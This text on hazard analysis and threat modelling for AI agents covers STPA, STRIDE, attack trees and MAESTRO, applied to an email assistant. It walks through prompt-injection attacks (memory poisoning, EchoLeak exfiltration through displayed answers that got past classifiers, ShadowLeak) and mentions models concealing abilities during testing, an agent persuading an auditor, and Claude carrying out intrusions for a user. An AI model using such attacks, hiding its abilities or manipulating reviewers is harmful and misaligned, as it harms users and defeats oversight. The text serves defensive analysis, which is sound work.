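Mylius also found a scenario in which the shutdown comes too late, but for a different reason. The security team detects an attempted theft and delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. The team tells itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because its causes lie in the company.

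Other scenarios combine technical and human causes. In one, a human auditor approves a suspicious piece of work because the agent persuaded them to. This requires an auditor who can be persuaded and a channel through which the agent can reach them, so the company could address either. In another, the software sends a command to clear the agent's memory, a bug leaves some of it intact, and nothing checks that the command worked.

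Mylius proposes using loss scenarios to check safety cases. The claim that a system is safe breaks down into claims that it prevents each loss, then each hazard, and so on down to each loss scenario. If there is no evidence of how the company has dealt with a scenario, the argument has a gap. When the system changes, this chain of claims shows which parts of the argument need revising.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists AI-specific causes in a table that analysts can use as prompts when they write loss scenarios. For instance, a model may act too fast for people to react, so they have to predict what it will do, and they may predict badly. They may underestimate the model because it has developed new abilities or concealed some during testing. Or they may see that they should switch it off but depend on it too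 much to do so.

Barrett and colleagues also describe how a period without accidents can weaken safeguards, because people may decide that a rule was unnecessary when they may just have been lucky. Following earlier work by Leveson, they argue that after an accident the organisation should address the event that triggered it and also find out why its controls had become weak enough for it to cause an accident. They recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes, which would apply to both drift and model replacement.

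Their table covers only the normal operation of a simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI. They left out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that modify themselves, and the managers and regulators above the people in control. They also caution that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

### Comparing STPA with FMEA

Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA because it is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact. They rejected fault trees, which trace an accident back through the failures that led to it, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger. Numerical risk models were also unsuitable because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps and no past catastrophe from which to estimate the probabilities.

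These are good reasons to choose STPA and FRAM for this problem, but they do not make FMEA redundant. Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, writing that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a different result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. One researcher applied STPA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not respond. Another applied FMEA to the same system without seeing the first analysis. The paper counts 13 hazards that both found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. (Its detailed table lists 11 rather than 9 for STPA alone, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA.) Because only one analyst used each method, some of the difference may be due to the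 analysts.

It is also doubtful that STPA is quicker than FMEA. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. STPA was the most effective at identifying software safety requirements, but it took the longest. Experienced engineers might be faster. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be worth the time, but not that it takes less time than FMEA.

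FMEA still has two advantages. Analysts examine each part in turn, and in the collision study 75% of the hazards that only FMEA found involved a component failure, compared with 54% of those that only STPA found. FMEA also includes a step for ranking the results. STPA analysts can trace every unsafe control action back to a loss and deal with the worst losses first, but this accounts only for severity, not likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often such problems occur. Sulaman and colleagues, however, got fuller explanations of each hazard's possible causes, including delayed signals, from STPA. The two methods complement each other, so a designer with enough time should use both.

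### How far to trust the results

STPA and FRAM both depend heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and list different hazards. Mylius, for example, lists 18 hazards for a broadly similar agent, more than twice as many as Carlucci and colleagues. Part of the difference is in scope, since Mylius concentrated on stolen data. Mylius also uses the word "hazard" more loosely. Mylius's main hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, although Leveson and Thomas advise against naming an individual component, such as the agent, in a hazard.

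Analysts now often give some of this work to AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that language models were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command could be unsafe. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a separate instance of the same model group them into 35 general types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios get attention and that the result is a set of candidates, not a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI tools. The hazards it identifies include a report issued with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

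Another weakness of the coding-agent study is that it relies on public documents. Carlucci and colleagues were surprised to find enough material to build a plausible model. But FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and company documents describe how they are supposed to work. The study therefore shows only that the four patterns could occur. An AI company could check its own records to find out whether they do. Carlucci and colleagues did drop two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

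FRAM also makes assumptions that may not hold for AI. It treats technology as steady and people as variable, so Carlucci and colleagues had to make an exception for the agent, whose output varies about as much as a person's. More seriously, it assumes that all the people and technology in the system are doing their best under imperfect conditions. STPA doesn't make this assumption, and Mylius used it on an agent that might be working against its developers. In FRAM, a gap in the monitoring matters because a bad change may happen to fall into it, but an attacker who knows which monitoring rule the staff removed can aim for the gap every time.

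## Threat models: adding an attacker

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft engineers, points out that a flaw that chance would trigger only once in a billion uses still matters if an attacker can deliberately create the conditions for it. An FMEA's occurrence scores are of little use in that case.

In software security, a threat model states what the designers want to protect, from whom, what those people can do and where they can get in. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions. "What are we working on?" usually leads to a diagram of the system. "What can go wrong?" produces a list of threats. For "What are we going to do about it?", a team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling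 Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changes this to whether the job was good enough. Shostack thinks the Manifesto's wording helps beginners but draws attention away from long-term improvement.

Shostack asks what can go wrong instead of asking about threats, partly because people argue about the word "threat". *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines the term precisely. A threat is any event that could harm the system, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible, and an attack is something an intruder does to exploit that weakness. Suppose an AI assistant handles an employee's email. One threat is that a stranger obtains confidential messages. The vulnerability might be that the assistant will forward mail to any address, and the attack might be sending an email that gets it to forward those messages to the stranger.

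### Drawing the email assistant

This assistant reads incoming mail, sends replies and keeps notes in memory from one day to the next. Its assets, the things worth protecting, include the confidential messages, the accuracy of the notes and the power to send mail in the employee's name. Its entry points, the places where someone can give it input, are mainly incoming email and the window where the employee types requests.

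Threat modellers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: interactors (the people and outside systems at the edges), processes (running programs), data stores (which hold information) and data flows (one-way arrows between the other elements). The assistant's diagram would have two interactors (outside correspondents and the employee), two processes (the harness and the model) and two data stores (the mailbox and the memory).

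Nine flows connect them. Correspondents send messages to the mailbox. The harness collects each new message, the employee's instructions and any relevant notes from memory, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns tool calls, and the harness carries them out by replying to a correspondent, storing a note or showing something to the employee.

Hernan and colleagues recommend checking that every data store has both a writer and a reader. In their example, a system for collecting sales figures, one database at first had no reader because the customer had not mentioned any. For the email assistant, the check is most useful for identifying who writes to the memory. If the model can store whatever it classifies as relevant in an incoming email, anyone who knows the employee's address has some influence over the memory.

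The designer next marks the trust boundaries. One separates outside correspondents from the mailbox. Another separates the employee from the harness, since someone else may be typing. If the model runs on another company's servers, a third separates the harness from the model. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. They advise designers to assume that people on the far side will do whatever they like, including ignoring the software they are supposed to use.

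### Going through STRIDE

Kohnfelder and Garg proposed six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The threats in each category violate a property that a secure system should have. Their paper circulated inside Microsoft and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the email assistant |
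|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes under the name of the employee's manager |
| Tampering | Integrity | A stranger's email leads the assistant to store a false note |
| Repudiation | Ability to prove who did what | The log shows that the assistant sent a message but not which email prompted it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant forwards private mail to an outside address |
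| Denial of service | Availability | Someone sends thousands of long emails and uses up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone who is only entitled to send the employee mail gets the assistant to search the mailbox |

Hernan and colleagues apply all six categories to processes. They consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows and data stores, and spoofing and repudiation for interactors. For the email assistant, this makes 49 questions: 12 about its processes, 6 about its data stores, 27 about its flows and 4 about its interactors. Many have quick answers, and a flow that strangers can reach deserves more time than one deep inside the system.

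The STRIDE categories overlap, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* cautions that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. For example, planting a false note in an agent's memory is tampering, but the note may later lead to information disclosure. The overlap matters little if the team only needs to find the threat and can list it under either heading.

Information disclosure also includes details of the assistant itself, such as the names of its tools and the rule that determines when it asks for approval. In a year of testing agents, Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on such details, and that testers could often get them just by asking the agent.

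### Attack trees

STRIDE starts with the parts of a system, whereas an attack tree starts with an attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top, and the branches are ways to achieve it, such as picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting the safe open. The attacker needs only one of the branches at an OR node but all of them at an AND node. For example, an eavesdropper must both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

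Analysts can attach a cost to each step. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. Here is a small tree for the email assistant, with illustrative costs:

- **Goal: obtain confidential messages about the firm's software** (OR, $300)
  - Bribe an employee: $30,000
  - Log in as the employee (AND, $5,000)
    - Steal the password: $1,000
    - Defeat the second login check: $4,000
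  - Misuse the assistant (AND, $300)
    - Get an instruction into its memory: $200
    - Have it recall the instruction at the right time: $100
    - Have it send mail to an outside address: $0, because nothing prevents this

If the harness refuses to send mail to unfamiliar addresses, that blocks the last step and therefore the whole branch. The cheapest attack then costs $5,000, and further work on the assistant will not raise that figure until the firm improves its login. Schneier drew a similar lesson from PGP, a program for encrypting email. Recording a user's passphrase as they typed it was easier than breaking the encryption, yet people argued about the length of the encryption keys.

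The calculation covers only the attacks that someone has thought of. Schneier suggests passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months, so that they can add branches. *ATAG* (2025) proposes a more automated alternative to threat lists, in which software generates attack graphs for systems of AI agents.

### Microsoft's memory-poisoning experiment

Microsoft's AI Red Team tried the third branch of this tree on a real email assistant, which Bryan and colleagues built with OpenAI's GPT-4o for their 2025 catalogue of agent failures. The assistant could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user. Its memory had separate areas for procedures, past events and facts, and the model decided what to store and when to look things up.

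The team sent the assistant one email with a planted instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outside address. The team then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each of the three responses. The ten that called for a reply were all about internal code, and the assistant forwarded confidential material in four of those cases. In the other six, it had not checked its memory before replying, so it never retrieved the planted instruction.

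Bryan and colleagues then changed the assistant's standing instructions to require it to search its memory before answering any email. The attack's success rate rose to over 80%. A developer might easily make the same change, since an assistant that doesn't check its memory is not very useful. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything.

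The exact rates are uncertain. Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%, and the experiment used one design and a model from 2024. But it does show that the attack works without any break-in, because the attacker only needed to combine two permissions the assistant already had, storing notes and sending mail.

Bryan and colleagues suggested two defences but did not report testing either. The first is to require approval from outside the model before anything enters the memory. Code can enforce this, although an employee who has to approve dozens of notes a day may stop reading them. The second is to check that a retrieved note is relevant and accurate before it affects what the assistant does. Checking relevance requires judging what a text means, and a well-written instruction could pass. Their general advice on memory is easier to enforce: keeping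 different kinds of memory apart, limiting which components can write to each, and letting users inspect and correct what the agent has stored.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers also found an attack of this sort on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Reddy and Gujral (2025) set out the threat model in *EchoLeak*. The attacker wants information from inside a company but has no account there and cannot put questions to Copilot. The attacker can only email an employee, but Copilot can read that email and anything else the employee can read.

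The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. When they later ask Copilot a question, its search may retrieve the attacker's message along with legitimate material. Instructions in the message lead Copilot to pick out sensitive information and hide it in a web request within its answer. The employee's software makes that request automatically when it displays the answer, sending the information to the attacker. The researchers got past a prompt injection classifier, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites.

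The security firm Aim Security discovered the problem in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both described an attack that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

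Sources also disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia (2025), writing on behalf of the discoverers in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, presents it as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because Ravia acknowledges that earlier attacks stole data through prompt injection, but says that they either required the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or severely limited what the attacker could take.

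For a threat modeller, the most useful detail is that the data got out through the display of an ordinary answer. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a diagram of its tools would have shown no route to the outside. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the request carrying the data came from the agent's servers instead of the user's computer, so the victim's own security software might not have been able to detect it. OpenAI fixed that problem in August 2025. A diagram of either product would have needed to include data flows that users don't think of as sending anything.

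### A boundary inside the prompt

In most software, a trust boundary runs between two elements of the diagram, and a program can check data as it crosses. For example, a mail server can scan an attachment for viruses, and the text of the message is harmless because no program will treat it as a command. The email assistant might treat it as one, because its prompt contains the stranger's message along with the employee's request and the notes from memory, and the model enforces no boundary between them.

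The main trust boundary therefore runs through the model's own input, where no one can place a fully reliable check, so designers have to check the model's output instead. If the prompt contains a stranger's email, the harness should treat the resulting tool call as though the stranger might have written it.

Memory can make the problem last longer. If the assistant copies a note from a stranger's email on Monday, it may retrieve the note on Thursday as if it were its own record. Unless the harness has stored the note's origin, neither the model nor the employee can distinguish it from notes the assistant wrote itself.

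*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. AP2 protects each purchase with digital signatures, so nobody can alter an order after it is signed. But an attacker can manipulate the product listings or messages that an agent reads beforehand. The agent may then produce a correctly signed order for something the user did not want.

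### The confused deputy

Ravia compares EchoLeak to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach protected data. This is the confused deputy problem, which also arose in the earlier case of the patching agent and the firewall logs. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts the incident behind the term, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s.

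Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that had permission to write files in its own directory, so that it could keep statistics on its use. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging information. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

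Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging information was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became unsafe when they gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. It was supposed to write the debugging file on the customer's authority but did so on Tymshare's.

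Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing the billing file's name, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, and the customer had no such capability.

The email assistant is in a similar position. The employee authorizes it to read the mailbox and send messages, and a stranger supplies an address. The mail server checks only whether the assistant is allowed to send mail, and it is. Stricter identity checks would not help, because the real assistant is using permissions it was given.

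However, a language model is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging information in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's tool call depends on the whole prompt, and no one can reliably determine whether it serves the employee or the stranger. Capabilities can still help if the harness withholds the dangerous ones whenever the prompt includes outside text. Several designs for containing a hijacked agent build on this idea.

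### New lists and a new framework

Security organisations have responded with their own catalogues and methods. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list for language models. The 2026 list for agents includes goal hijacking, compromised components from suppliers, and rogue agents. A team working on the email assistant could quickly check the lists for anything its own analysis had missed.

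Ten broad headings leave out a lot of detail. *MCP-38* (2026) describes 38 threats to systems that connect agents to tools through MCP. It separates direct from indirect prompt injection because they require different detection methods.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It grew out of a table that Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations produced in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). A team worried about poisoned memory could look there for ways an attacker might poison an agent's memory. ATLAS is less helpful for deciding what to fix first. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a criticism that ATLAS has no way to rank risks by impact.

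MAESTRO, a complete threat-modeling method described in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each. The table applies these layers to the email assistant.

| Layer | Possible threat to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model has a hidden trigger from its training |
| 2. Data operations | Someone poisons the stored notes |
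| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library used by the harness contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder takes over the server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The activity log exposes private messages |
| 6. Security and compliance | An attacker evades the AI that screens incoming mail |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Another agent impersonates a colleague's assistant |

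After working through the layers, the team looks for threats that cross them. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a server (layer 4) and poisons the agent's data (layer 2), which corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1). The team then ranks the threats, plans and implements defences, and keeps monitoring the system.

It is no clearer which layer a threat belongs to than which STRIDE category it belongs to. Huang's lists for the seven layers do not name prompt injection, although it appears later as a threat to conversational agents. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a comparison of the two methods by the security firm Bishop Fox, puts an agent's excessive permissions under layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another.

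### Is STRIDE enough?

Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it needs substantial additions, because it offers no guidance on poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) likewise argues that STRIDE and OWASP's lists don't cover an agent's reasoning, and uses MAESTRO instead. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains that STRIDE describes what attackers do to a system's logic, such as gaining access to a file, whereas prompt injection changes what the model concludes. *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds one for attacks specific to agents.

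STRIDE's categories still accommodate the new threats. *MCPThreatHive* notes that all 38 threats in *MCP-38* fit within STRIDE. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) classifies the hijacking of an agent's instructions as tampering and information disclosure, and *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to language-model systems after adapting the definitions. The 1999 paper anticipates part of the problem by listing "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process" as an example of elevation of privilege, which is close to what happens when a model follows instructions in an email.

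But it is much easier to fit a known threat into a category than to use the category to discover an unknown one. An analyst who asks how someone might tamper with the assistant's memory may think only of an intruder who breaks into the database. Someone who already knows about prompt injection will also think of instructions planted in an ordinary email. Broad categories work well for the second analyst but may give the first false confidence. They also complicate the opposing argument. *MCP-38* describes three of its threats as having no OWASP equivalent, yet its own table places all three under OWASP's heading for compromised suppliers.

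Bishop Fox sensibly bases the choice of method on what the agent does. Its example is an agent that books flights for a company's staff. If the agent only looks up travel profiles in an internal database, it faces much the same threats as an ordinary program would, and STRIDE is adequate. If it also reads airlines' data and company policies and handles approvals, it acts as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and Bishop Fox recommends using both methods. It adds that some organisations treat their own agents as potential insider threats from the start.

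One of its examples is hard to fit into STRIDE. An airline could lower its ticket prices and raise its fees, so that an agent looking for the cheapest ticket chooses a flight that costs more overall. The airline has not broken into anything or falsified its prices. This is more like the gym booking agent's specification gaming than a break-in, and a hazard analysis might reveal it sooner than any list of attacks.

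### Evidence that one method finds more

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone had measured how many real threats each method misses. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. They reported that STRIDE had found an otherwise unnoticed design problem in nearly every case at Microsoft. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how STRIDE compares with other methods.

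Experiments on STRIDE have mostly compared versions of it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) had some teams examine each element of a home-monitoring system and others examine each interaction between elements. It measured how productive the teams were and what share of their reported threats were genuine. Unlike the original experiment, it did not count the threats the teams missed.

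The payment study by Aviv and colleagues comes closer to a comparison between frameworks. Using MAESTRO, they catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and built working demonstrations that covered all eight. They also compared the catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, an AI tool that generates STRIDE threat models. The demonstrations are good evidence that MAESTRO can lead analysts to real threats. The comparison is weaker evidence about which method finds more threats, because it uses only one list from each method, and the STRIDE list came from an automated tool rather than a team of people.

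A fairer test would give several teams the same agent before its release and assign each team a method. Independent testers would then attack the agent, and the researchers would count how many of the successful attacks each team had predicted. No one has run this test yet, but the choice of framework probably matters less than the quality of the diagram. A team that draws every source of text in the prompt and every route by which data can leave has a reasonable chance of finding an attack like EchoLeak with STRIDE. If the team omits the route through the displayed answer, it may miss the attack even with MAESTRO's seven layers.

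## When to assume the worst

A threat model usually lists more dangers than a team has time to deal with, and many of them are very unlikely. The team can weigh each danger by its probability, or it can make a worst-case assumption and design as if the agent will take the most harmful action open to it, however unlikely that is. The two approaches can favour different safeguards.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

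Let *A* be the set of actions that a deployment permits. It includes everything the agent's tools, credentials and network access allow, whether or not anyone wants the agent to do it. An action here can also be a sequence of tool calls, since several harmless steps may do harm together. For each action *a* in *A*, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the agent takes it during one run, and *L*(*a*) the loss that would follow. Then:

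expected loss per run = Σ *p*(*a*)*L*(*a*), added up over all the actions in *A*

worst-case loss = max *L*(*a*), the largest loss from any action in *A*

Expected loss is the average amount the organisation would lose per run over a very large number of runs. Worst-case loss is the most it could lose from a single action, however unlikely that loss is.

A designer can change *A*, *L* or *p*. Removing the agent's permission to delete databases changes *A*. Keeping a spare copy changes *L*. Better training, clearer instructions or a monitor that catches most mistakes changes *p*. Only changes to *A* or *L* can lower the worst-case loss, and only if they remove the most harmful action or reduce its harm. The worst-case loss is then that of the next most harmful action.

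Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and runs 10,000 times a year. In each run it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a database, which would cost the company $2 million. The company can expect 0.1 deletions a year, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. The company then makes deletions recoverable, which cuts the cost of each one from $2 million to $10,000 in staff time and interrupted service. The agent still makes the mistake just as often, but the expected loss falls to $1,000 a year.

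To get the same expected loss from a better model alone, the company would need one that makes the mistake 200 times less often, or once in 20 million runs. A single deletion would still cost $2 million. The company would also struggle to confirm that the model was that good. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 20 million would take 60 million runs without a deletion, or 6,000 years at the company's pace. Confirming even the original rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 30 years, whereas the company can test its backups at any time.

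An average also describes any one year poorly. Before the change, the company had about a 90% chance of getting through a year with no deletion, and otherwise it lost at least $2 million. A large firm could treat such losses as a running cost, but a small firm that would go bankrupt could not, because it would not survive to see the good years that bring the average down.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

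People assume the worst for different reasons, which they often confuse. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes these reasons in the context of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The table lists five of them, each with a suitable reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason | When it applies | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
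|---|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for the worst action | An attacker or a hostile AI influences what happens | The action is odd, but an opponent will pick it because it does harm |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Chance decides, and few outcomes are good | It is actually quite likely, so we should compare our estimates |
| The designer wants a solution that works everywhere | Milder assumptions may not hold in every setting | A design that copes with this will also cope with easier cases |
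| Work on bad cases makes the most difference | Ordinary cases will probably go well anyway | It is unlikely, but effort is worth more here than elsewhere |
| Many unlikely problems add up | Success requires avoiding all of them | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth ruling out with the rest |

A sixth reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans are generally too optimistic.

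Alignment researchers often confuse an opponent with bad luck, according to Shlegeris. The risk from bad luck depends on how common the bad possibilities are, while the risk from an opponent depends on whether any exist that the opponent could find. Training an AI model is a search through a vast number of possible models, but the training process is not trying to find a dangerous one. If half the models it might find were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. By contrast, a hostile AI looking for a plan that its ten human reviewers will miss needs only one such plan.

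Cryptographers assume the worst to make their methods general. When they design a way to send private messages, they suppose that an eavesdropper reads everything the two parties send each other, though they know this is usually false. A method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If they find no such method, they learn that they must protect the connection some other way.

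Extra work changes the outcome most when success and failure are about equally likely. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for cases that are worse than expected, but by the same reasoning, someone who expects disaster should concentrate on cases that are better than expected.

Unlikely problems can add up. Shlegeris imagines, for example, a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the data. That is improbable, but there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%.

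One reader complained that Shlegeris's list lacks a clear thread. Mary Phuong's distinction, which Shlegeris quotes at the end, provides one by separating the belief that events will go badly from the choice to concentrate on cases where they do. The arguments from an opponent and from mostly bad possibilities concern what will happen, while those from generality and the value of effort concern where to work. A company can therefore design for a deleted database even if it doesn't expect anyone to delete it.

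### The persistent attacker

Security engineers mostly assume the worst because they expect an opponent. Schneier (2008), in *The security mindset*, describes their habit of looking at a system as an adversary would and considering how it could fail rather than how it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that alignment researchers need the same habit.

The Economist suggested in 2025 that AI engineers should learn from the builders of Victorian England, who made their structures stronger than necessary because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, accepts the comparison for reliability but not for security. In application security, Willison writes, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and find it, whereas flaws in iron occur by chance.

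The formula for an agent's repeated errors applies to attacks too. If a defence fails against 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of succeeding at least once. This calculation rests on three premises:

1. The attempts are independent, so each has a 1% chance of success however many have failed before.
2. Retries are free, meaning that they cost the attacker almost nothing and do not alert the defender.
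3. Someone wants the result enough to keep trying.

Published tests contradict the assumption that repeated attacks succeed or fail independently. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

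In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, with the model's reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 18 scenarios, but it did so in only 7, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others.

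A 1% failure rate could mean that a defence fails one time in a hundred in every situation, or that it always fails in one situation in a hundred and never in the others. In the second case, an attacker with a single target will probably never get in, but an attacker who will accept any target can try many until one is vulnerable. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes.

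Attackers can also improve. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The stronger version had a 19.47% success rate against Sonnet 5 and succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. A failure rate describes a defence against a particular attacker, so the calculation with 300 attempts can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

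Repeated attempts usually carry some disadvantage for an attacker. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes inviting readers of a programmers' forum to email an agent and trick it into revealing a secret. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. Within three days it had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, and none got the secret. The volume of email made later attempts harder. Google suspended the agent's email account, and after a few hundred attacks the agent began to dismiss messages as probable prompt injections. It also wrote in its memory that so many emails suggested a coordinated security exercise.

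Anthropic likewise notes that real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, an attacker can sign up for the same product, fail hundreds of times in private and then send the target only the wording that worked. The Gray Swan tests suggest that such practice carries over from one model to another. The firm trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and then used it unchanged on newer ones, although in the same scenarios.

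Whether it is reasonable to assume a motivated attacker depends on what the agent can reach. Few people would spend weeks attacking an agent that sorts a walking club's photographs. Even in Irarrázaval's challenge, which offered a bounty, most attacks were single attempts. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would have been more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. People do persist when they stand to gain more. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, relays a security firm's account of an unknown user who sought Claude's help breaking into government networks. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and executed thousands of commands on those networks. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

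The 95% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real agent, but the argument holds well enough for an agent that reads strangers' messages, has access to something valuable and runs on a product anyone can buy and practise attacking. Developers accept much of this argument. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, it added that this "still represents meaningful risk".

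Willison argues that the standard fix for SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and that correcting a mistake restores full protection. This is his answer to people who often tell him that no security measure is perfect, so one that works 99% of the time is still worth having. Prompt injection has no equally reliable fix inside the model, so it makes more sense to demand complete protection from the software around it, for example by blocking the route through which stolen data would leave, and to treat a 99% defence as a useful addition.

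### Schneier's objection

Schneier recommends thinking like an attacker but objects to worst-case thinking, which *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (Schneier, 2010) defines as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He argues that this ignores the likelihood of the outcome and the downsides of the precautions. It also unfairly requires anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible.

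Schneier adds that worst-case thinking can support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power station might melt down, but a country without it might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy. Worst-case thinking also rewards ignorance, since the less people know, the more they can imagine. Schneier calls such thinking "possibilistic" rather than probabilistic. *Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the example of the "1% doctrine" attributed to former US vice president Dick Cheney, under which a 1% chance of a terrorist catastrophe calls for the same response as a certainty.

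If managers at the company whose database could be deleted treated a deletion as certain every year, they would spend up to $2 million a year to prevent it. The expected loss is only $200,000, so if the company could survive a deletion, it would waste most of that money.

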